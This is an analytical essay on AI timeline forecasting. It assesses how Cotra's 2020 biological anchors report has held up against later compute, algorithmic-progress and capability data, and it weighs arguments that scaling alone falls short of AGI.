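Cotra's defenders can accept that every anchor is doubtful and still hope that combining several is better than relying on one. Yudkowsky replies with a joke, Moore's law of mad science, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum. Someone could estimate that minimum in five ways, put a wide range around each estimate and combine them, but the result would still be based on guesses with no connection to the facts.

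Averaging does help when the estimates are of the same thing and their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose n estimates each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When six estimates are each off by three orders of magnitude, their average is off by about 1.2 orders of magnitude if the errors are independent, and by about 2.3 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If all six are too high for the same reason, averaging does not remove that bias.

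Four of Cotra's six anchors use the same estimate of what it takes to run a transformative model, and all six depend on the same forecasts of prices and spending, so their agreement is less impressive than it seems. Alexander noticed that four of the six give dates within twenty years of 2050, although the biological figures behind them range over seventeen orders of magnitude. In Cotra's model, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year before it nears its limits, so two anchors that differ by a factor of 10,000 give dates only ten years apart.

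Cotra used the weights as probabilities rather than to average the anchors, so combining the distributions makes the forecast wider, not narrower. This is a sensible way to express doubt if one of the anchors is probably near the truth and the weights have some justification. It is less informative when the weights are mostly intuition, because the median then reflects that intuition. Alexander found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result, since the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. He could not tell whether the method had worked as intended or had been lucky.

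A wide forecast can also look more modest than it is. Being unsure of one's own forecast is not automatically a reason to favour a later date, or 2050 in particular. In the dialogue, a character called Humbali insists that anyone unsure of their own view should move towards Open Philanthropy's, because its range is wider. (Yudkowsky makes clear that Open Philanthropy never argued this.) But a forecast with a median 50,000 years away is wider still, and hardly anyone would call it modest, since it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years.

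The debate resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. One commenter defended biological anchors as a bad way to predict timelines, but better than any other that people had tried. Another asked how much the best available argument should change anyone's mind if it is still rather crazy. People will make crazy arguments for a given date whether or not it is right, so finding one is little evidence for that date.

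Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AGI arriving in the 2050s, then meets an argument that is twice as likely to exist if AGI arrives then as if it doesn't. The probability rises to 33%. If the argument is only 1.1 times as likely to exist, the probability rises to about 22%. The first commenter thought biological anchors had a moderate chance of being a good general framework, and that people should update substantially on them, especially if they began with only vague opinions. Yudkowsky puts the ratio at almost exactly one, which would leave the probability at about 20%.

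Alexander sided slightly with Cotra and said his update from the report was not "literally zero". He was persuaded partly by Shulman's view of how computation leads to new methods and by Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. His forecast changed little because surveys and forecasting sites had already led him to expect AGI between the 2040s and the 2060s.

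Christiano's comparison is weak support for such an important step. The commenter who defended the anchors wanted it repeated with more technologies, and with the technology of 1950 and 2000, to see whether the gap between human technology and nature stays about the same. Alexander's own example suggests that it may not, since solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than plants a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

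## How has the 2020 forecast held up?

By 2026, Cotra's basic mechanism had held up well. AI companies built much larger data centres, models improved as training computation grew, and better algorithms acted roughly like extra computation. But effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected, so the forecast date was too late. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

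The table compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. The figures for spending and the largest training run come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Input | Cotra in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025 |
| Spending | Grows 1.4-fold a year after 2025 | About 3-fold a year |
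| FLOP per dollar | Grows 1.3-fold a year | 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year | About 3-fold a year |

Cotra's figure for the largest run in 2025 was probably right to within a factor of a few. xAI's Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP that February. The spending figures are less comparable, because Epoch AI counts the purchase price of the whole computing cluster, while Cotra counted the cost of one run. Even so, budgets have been growing much faster than Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

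Alexander estimates that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. His estimate combines 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. (The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.) Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow only 1.3-fold a year, which implies that they expected physical computation to grow about 2.8-fold.

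These figures draw on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but Crox reports a wider gap, 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold. He uses the same threefold annual improvement in algorithms, but gets 12 because he assumes physical computation grows four- to fivefold a year, not 3.6-fold. His 2.5 comes from the original settings of Davidson's online model, in which physical computation roughly doubles each year and algorithms improve about 1.24-fold.

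The share of the error that comes from algorithms depends on which figures are used. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude, but only a little over half of the gap between 2.5 and 12.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year also fits Cotra's forecast better. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon requirement. Training compute would reach that requirement in 2049, near Cotra's median date, if it grew 2.5-fold a year, in 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold, and in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold.

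### Why the image study misled

Hernandez and Brown's image study, Cotra's main source on algorithms, implies that efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold, while a later estimate is 3-fold. On a log scale, Cotra's adjustment explains just under a third of the gap between her figure and the later one, and the rest comes from the study's lower estimate.

Other evidence from the time would not have helped much. Cotra also knew of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study by Katja Grace. Christiano thought its results fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months, which are longer than the 7.6 months implied by threefold progress a year.

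According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. A scaling law shows how the same improvement can look small on one task and large on another. Suppose an old and a new method both have a loss of 1 after one unit of computation. With more computation C, the old method's loss falls as C^(−0.05) and the new method's as C^(−0.06):

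| Target loss | Old method needs | New method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁶ units | 10⁵ units | 10-fold |
| 0.25 | 10¹² units | 10¹⁰ units | 100-fold |

The gain measured at the easier target was a tenth of the gain at the harder one. Matching a 2012 classifier was the easier kind of target, while AI companies are always working on the harder kind. Cotra had expected measurements at the easier kind to overstate the gain at the harder kind.

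The threefold figure is less certain than a count of FLOP. Crox warns that efficiency may improve at different rates in different domains, and that better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on computation.

### Davidson's model and its update

Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's accounting but lets AI speed up its own development. It assumes AI can do more of the economy's tasks as effective compute grows, and weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson's central guess was that going from 20% of tasks to all of them would take 10,000 times more effective compute. As AI takes over research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster. Investors also spend much more once they see what AI could earn.

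Alexander reports that these feedback loops moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. In the central run of the online version, AI can do every task people did in 2020 by about 2040. Crox made two changes to that run:

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
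| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then added a gradual slowdown in growth and ran optimistic and pessimistic versions, which gave an average date of about 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but using those numbers alone moves the date only to 2034. The remaining shift comes from cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

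The lower requirement is largely a guess. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, partly by inferring their size from the prices their developers charged. He then assumed that these systems could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. To extrapolate to full automation, he used Davidson's estimate, also a judgement, that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP.

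Different guesses give very different dates. If the 2024 systems could do only 1% of research tasks and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the requirement rises to 10³⁵ FLOP. If growth is also slower, full automation arrives in the mid-2030s. In Crox's most optimistic version, the 2024 systems could do 10% of tasks, the gap is 4.5 orders of magnitude, and AI does every task by the end of 2026. That has not happened. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, found in November 2026 that human researchers still controlled AI development at Anthropic.

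### Where the largest models stand

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison of the largest models of 2026 with Cotra's anchors. The computation used in the largest training run had been growing 4.6-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth from Grok-3 gives an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run by the end of 2026.

Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so the comparison also has to include algorithmic progress. Threefold growth for six years is a gain of about 730, which raises the total to 1.5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP:

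| Anchor | Median with 2020 algorithms | Estimated 2026 run as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 150 times |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | About a seventh |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 1/2,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 1/20,000 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 1/70 million |

The evolution anchor is another three orders of magnitude higher. Models have passed the lifetime median without becoming transformative, which is some evidence against that anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5% weight. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest training run would reach the medium-horizon median in early 2031.

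That date assumes algorithms keep improving well beyond the limits Cotra set. Algorithms improving threefold a year would reach the 100-fold limit for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in just over four years, and the 1,000-fold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in just over six.

If the medium-horizon limit held, the requirement would stop falling at 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, and physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year would reach it in about 2034. Correcting Cotra's algorithmic forecast therefore requires changing the limits as well as the rate. It also requires assuming that gains measured on today's models carry over to a transformative model.

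### Why a time horizon is not a training horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR estimates it by giving a model software tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours.

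The longer estimates are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR estimated that only 19 tasks in its test would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours, the limit of what the test could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

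The trend in time horizons is clearer than any single result. They doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

These results may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real research tasks are messier, and that AI can complete only much shorter ones. At 80% reliability, the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. But Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The two observations are compatible because these tasks had unusually precise specifications.

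Alexander uses METR's results to test Cotra's anchors. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, so he rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. But he confuses Cotra's effective horizon length, which is about feedback during training, with METR's time horizon, which is about what the finished model can do.

The two can be far apart, because a language model gets feedback on every word it predicts in training but can later do a job that takes a person hours. If it learned to do such jobs mainly from that feedback, that would support the short-horizon anchor. But developers also train models on whole tasks, which lengthens the effective horizon by an amount that METR's test can't measure. A better test of the short-horizon anchor would be whether a model trained with well over 10³¹ effective FLOP still fell far short of TAI. By the estimate above,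 no model had used that much by the end of 2026.

Time horizons are more useful for judging whether a transformative system needs to learn tasks that take years. Cotra argues that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a team can split up a month-long software project and nearly always should split up a year-long one. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, copies of it might complete projects of any size, with some managing others.

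Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But even partial success would weaken the case for the long-horizon anchor, because developers would have less need to train models on tasks that last for years.

Forecasters therefore disagree about how long a time horizon AI needs. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, that AI could seriously speed up its own development with a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) were unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding.

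### One wrong number or a failed method?

Alexander thinks that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is too generous, because the assumptions about spending after 2025 and the limits on algorithmic progress also needed large corrections. But the same method gives a plausible date once these inputs are changed, so the forecast's error does not by itself show that the method failed.

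At least two critics had noticed the weak input earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Hobbhahn, with two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that progress would be faster. He also objected, as Barnett did, that Cotra used single values for the trends.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined the forecast in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. Someone who appears to be Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed, and that rounding its rate up would still have given too late a date. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply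 a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

The revision shows that the 2020 forecast could have given an earlier date with different inputs. It is weak evidence that social pressure determined the original date, because Cotra could also have changed the inputs in response to new arguments.

One defender of the method, replying to Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, blamed the error on Cotra's failure to account for AI speeding up research before it becomes transformative. Alexander judged in February 2026 that this effect had barely begun, so it can't explain much of the error up to 2025.

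METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By October 2026, most of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to research, and none came from faster growth in training computation. In Cotra's accounting, this acceleration would count as faster algorithmic progress.

### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

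Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, are the strongest candidate for the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. They work through a problem at length before answering, so developers can improve results by using more computation when running them as well as when training them. Time horizons began to grow faster at about the same time.

Cotra's model tracks only training computation, so it misses part of this change. Each earlier GPT model used about 100 times the training computation of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Someone who looked only at training computation would have expected a smaller improvement.

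Alexander does not think reasoning models are a large enough change to count as a new paradigm. Extra reasoning has a limit, because a developer pays for it every time the model runs, and at some point hiring a person is cheaper. Reasoning models are also still large neural networks that first learn by predicting text. They look more like a major improvement to the existing approach than a break that would make computation a poor basis for forecasts.

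Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that AI would arrive sooner, either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because researchers found new ones. So far, most of the progress has come from existing methods. In the December 2025 discussion, one commenter inferred from Yudkowsky's remarks and a bet that Yudkowsky's median was 2028 to 2030. By that reading, his forecast will beat Cotra's if AI capable of replacing humanity arrives before about 2037. Yudkowsky replied that he had maintained that nobody knew the date, and that he had called Cotra's too late only because people insisted he say whether it was too early or too late.

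### How Cotra's forecast has changed

In 2022, Cotra moved the median date for TAI to 2040. Cotra wrote at the time that most of the change came from further thought and discussion, not from events in the world. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Cotra expected AI that outperforms the best human experts at any remote computer work "probably in the early 2030s". Cotra thought that within another year or two, such systems might control enough robots to produce more of themselves.

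Cotra's shorter-term forecasts have also moved quickly. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform top experts in every field by then. Cotra's median forecast for the longest METR time horizon was then 24 hours, but by March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

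Cotra, who now works at METR, commented in November on METR's findings about Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra did not give a new date for TAI in the comment.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of TAI by 2060 at 50%. In the December 2025 discussion, a commenter who is evidently Karnofsky put the chance by about 2031 above 50%. After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

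Alexander's own forecast is later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a median of 2034 for AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives an even chance that AI would then take at least ten more years to do half of those jobs in practice. Cotra's date is when training becomes affordable, so even with the right inputs it could fall a decade before the economic change that defines TAI.

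## Is scaling alone many orders of magnitude short of AGI?

Forecasts of AGI around 2030 assume that algorithms keep improving and computation keeps growing. A sceptic can argue that if algorithms stopped improving today, more computation alone would fall far short. Biological estimates of the training requirement run from about 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP, roughly the span between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon networks. The largest training run of 2026 probably used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about 5 to 10 orders of magnitude too little. Money, chips and power seem to allow only about three orders of magnitude of growth by 2030.

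The argument doesn't depend on exact figures. Even if the biological estimates were all a hundred times too high, developers would still need between 500 and 50 million times as much computation as they used in 2026. Other versions of the argument don't use the training anchors. One starts from scaling laws, and another from the cost of running a model that computes as much as a brain.

### How much room is left?

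Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 625, or 2.8 orders of magnitude.

Part of this could come from AI companies taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so taking all of it would give OpenAI at most ten times as much. A company couldn't put all of that into one training run, because it also needs chips to serve customers and test ideas. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 chips for about three months, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000.

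Developers have also been training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* suggests that training runs could stop getting longer after 2027. Budgets cannot grow at the present rate for long either. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years of that growth would take it to about $640 billion.

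However, earlier estimates of how much further training could grow were too low. In 2023, an article in the magazine Asterisk calculated the possible growth if developers let data transfers take at most twice as long as they did then. Because memory was improving slowly, training could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The largest run at the time had used about 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025, xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶, or 50 times as much. The article did allow that better software could loosen the limit, letting training grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030.

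### Physical or effective computation?

The sceptic's subtraction mixes two units. The biological requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, but the figure for the largest run counts physical operations carried out with 2026 algorithms. With the estimated 730-fold gain from algorithms since 2020, the gap at the end of 2026 is much smaller:

| | Physical FLOP | Effective FLOP, 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
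| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Orders of magnitude short of 10³² | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Orders of magnitude short of 10³⁷ | 9.7 | 6.8 |

Using effective compute removes 2.9 orders of magnitude from the gap. This is consistent with the assumption that algorithms stop improving today, since developers would keep the algorithms they already have. The physical gap is the extra computation developers would need in a stranger scenario, where they also forgot everything they had learned since 2020.

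With 2026 algorithms, the requirement is roughly 10²⁹ physical FLOP for the short-horizon network and 10³⁴ for the long-horizon one. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and using unrounded figures, the short-horizon network would cost about $140 billion, which a very large company or a government might manage. The long-horizon network would cost about $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. If computation kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach the lower requirement in less than three years and the higher one in almost ten. The argument that scaling alone is many orders of magnitude short of AGI is therefore strong for the long-horizon network but weak for the short-horizon one.

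A comment by David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, complicates the correction. Cotra's penalty for AI relative to the brain drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020, so making them twenty years earlier or later would have given a similar penalty. If the penalty applies equally well to the algorithms of 2026, the requirement hasn't fallen and the larger gap still applies.

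The objection applies to only part of the estimate. Cotra used experiments with the methods of the time to estimate how much data a network needs, and better methods can reduce that amount. But gains on today's models may not carry over fully to AGI, so the true gap could lie between the two columns.

The gap has also been closing quickly. GPT-3 was 11.5 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's medium-horizon median, and about seven of those had been closed by the end of 2026, measured in effective compute.

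### Does a small fall in loss mean a small gain in ability?

The scaling-law version of the argument starts from the finding that ten times the computation lowers a language model's loss by only about 11%. Another 2.8 orders of magnitude of training computation would therefore lower loss by about 28%, which sounds like too little to get from a chatbot to a system that can do a scientist's work.

Past models show why the percentage is misleading. GPT-2 could write coherent sentences, but its text usually broke down into repetition after about a paragraph. GPT-4, trained with very roughly 10,000 times as much computation, did well on programming problems and the bar exam. By the same rule, that much more computation lowers loss by 37%, but nobody in 2019 could have predicted from that figure that a model would pass the bar exam.

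Part of the problem is that total loss includes the floor that no amount of training removes. What matters for imitation is the rest, called the reducible loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, fitted this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With the fitted exponents, ten times the computation cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

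The reducible loss also measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's text from a person's. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains that halving this loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs. By the formula above, halving it takes about 90 times the computation.

These returns are still slow, which partly supports the scaling-law argument. But measured ability has grown faster. METR's time horizons have been doubling almost twice a year, while effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, which would lengthen convincing text by only about 40%. The two measures track different things, and the time horizon is closer to what an employer cares about.

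### A requirement without biology

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used the link between loss and detection to estimate the training requirement. Their method, which they developed at Epoch AI and call the direct approach, uses no figures from the brain. They assume that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if a judge cannot tell them apart.

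In the chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also play superb Go in a style no person would use, so being easy to tell from an expert doesn't mean it plays worse. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed, because imitating an expert is only one way to match their work and other ways may need less.

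For text, the calculation has three inputs. The scaling law supplies the reducible loss for a given amount of computation. The second input is how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one, and the third is how much text the model must produce before the judge catches it. For a judge who wants to be 90% sure:

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × judge's slowdown / reducible loss

At 10²⁷ FLOP, the reducible loss is about 0.067, and an ideal judge would need about 26 tokens. Epoch AI assumes that human judges are 53 times slower, which gives about 1,400 tokens, or a thousand words. Working backwards from longer texts gives the requirement with 2022 algorithms:

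| Text needed to catch the model | Approximate training FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 10²⁸ |
| 5,600 tokens (a typical scientific paper) | 10³¹ |
| 21,000 tokens (middle of the range) | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 222,000 tokens (high end) | 10⁴¹ |

Barnett's central range in *A proposed method for forecasting AI* was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, with a hard upper limit of 10⁴⁰. This range overlaps heavily with the biological estimates, so a sceptic can argue for most of the same shortfall in compute without relying on comparisons to the brain.

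The agreement is less impressive once the inputs vary. Epoch AI took the judge's slowdown from an internal poll in which the central 70% of answers ranged from about 10 to 290. Going from 10 to 290 changes the training requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude, because each doubling of the length of convincing text takes so much computation. *Now this is forecasting* finds that reasonable changes to the untested inputs move the forecast date by decades. The scaling law is also uncertain, since researchers fitted it to internet text rather than scientific papers. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) praises the method's elegance but notes that such laws have many adjustable parts.

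The inputs can be measured, unlike the anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed revealing text to volunteers one word at a time and paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. They also suggested testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers know how much computation it took to reach human level. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* says that the approach will most likely prove useless, but that existing forecasting models are probably worse.

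A recent result for images illustrates the difficulty with the judge. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), US adults could pick out images from early versions of the generator Midjourney 71% of the time, but only 54% of the time for models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. Ordinary viewers are easier to fool than an expert, and a convincing picture doesn't show that a model could carry out an illustrator's commission. Similarly, a convincing scientific paper doesn't show that a model could do a scientist's work, which also includes choosing the question and doing the experiments.

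Epoch AI combined the direct approach with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when TAI will arrive. Because the direct approach gives an upper bound on the compute required, Epoch AI lowered each estimate by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by five-sevenths. This reduces a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³². The forecast gave a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and a median of 2029, compared with 8% by 2030 in Cotra's model. Epoch AI did not present this forecast as its overall view, but it shows that TAI could arrive early even if it requires far more compute than today's training runs, provided that algorithms keep improving and budgets keep growing.

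### Must a model compute as much as a brain?

The running-cost version of the argument allows that somebody may train an AGI, then asks whether anyone could afford to use it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set the bar at AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

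| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI-caused delays don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
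| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The least likely step is getting running costs down to $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to match. That is 10,000 to 100,000 times the target, and they expected better hardware to close only one or two orders of magnitude of the gap.

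Their estimate of the brain's computing power determines the result. It is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the same price per operation, a model that matched Carlsmith's figure would cost $2.50 an hour, and one that needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, as Cotra assumed, would cost $25. Their range is possible, but it is far above Carlsmith's central figure.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that AGI might need far less computation than a brain, or far more. Current models are evidence that it needs less, at least for some kinds of work. By the scaling law above, the best use of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is to train a model with about a trillion parameters. Such a model would need about 10¹³ FLOP to process the five tokens a person reads in a second, which is a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Developers often train models smaller than the law's optimum to make them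 cheaper to run. If models of this size can do research-level mathematics, difficult intellectual work does not always require as much computation as the brain performs.

Raising the cost step alone from 16% to 90% lifts the total only to about 2.2%, because the forecast still multiplies it by nine other factors. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* asked what the first 60% refers to. The reasoning behind that figure draws on everything that can go wrong in a complicated project, including problems that later steps also seem to cover. If so, multiplying the steps counts those problems twice.

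The estimate also depends on the target. Someone who expects AI to automate research before it can do a plumber's job will not need the step about robots. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a 47% chance of TAI before 2043, more than a hundred times the result of the chain. TAI is a different threshold from doing nearly all valuable work at human cost, but that difference can't explain so large a disagreement.

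### Does reasoning count as scaling?

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning at run time. If "scaling" means only training larger models to predict more text, these gains don't count as scaling. Scaling alone may then fall short of AGI, but no leading developer now relies on it alone.

Reinforcement learning fits easily into the anchors because they count every operation used in training. Reasoning at run time doesn't fit as easily, but it too uses computation, which developers can buy more of. At the prices Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, running a model that takes 10¹³ FLOP/s costs 2.5 cents an hour, so the model could do a thousand times as much reasoning for each second of useful work and still meet the target of $25 an hour.

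That overstates the room somewhat, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time moving data. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the better results, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The newer model scored higher in less time, so something had also improved in training.

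### What systems of late 2026 can and cannot do

Current systems are still clearly worse than people at some important things, as we would expect if AGI is two to seven orders of magnitude away in effective compute, but the pattern of their weaknesses is odd.

In mathematics, AI models have already surpassed most experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, and had earlier helped solve long-standing open questions. None of this required a training run anywhere near 10³² FLOP. A sceptic can answer that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which lets a model practise on millions of problems, and that most jobs lack such a check.

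ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss on those grounds. It puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without explaining the rules, so the model has to explore and learn. When the test appeared in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. At fivefold growth a year, training computation would have roughly doubled in those six months, so the jump can't have needed several orders of magnitude more computation.

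The result is relevant to the argument for a long training horizon, which depends on the claim that models learn far more slowly than people. Cotra estimated that about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model to learn a new video game as fast as a person does, and the largest runs of 2026 used perhaps a hundred times as much. But small puzzle environments are much simpler than a profession. The score also depends on the setup. ARC Prize found that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

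When GPT-6 Astra launched, Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought AGI had arrived. It had not arrived by Cotra's definition, which requires AI to match people at everything. In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

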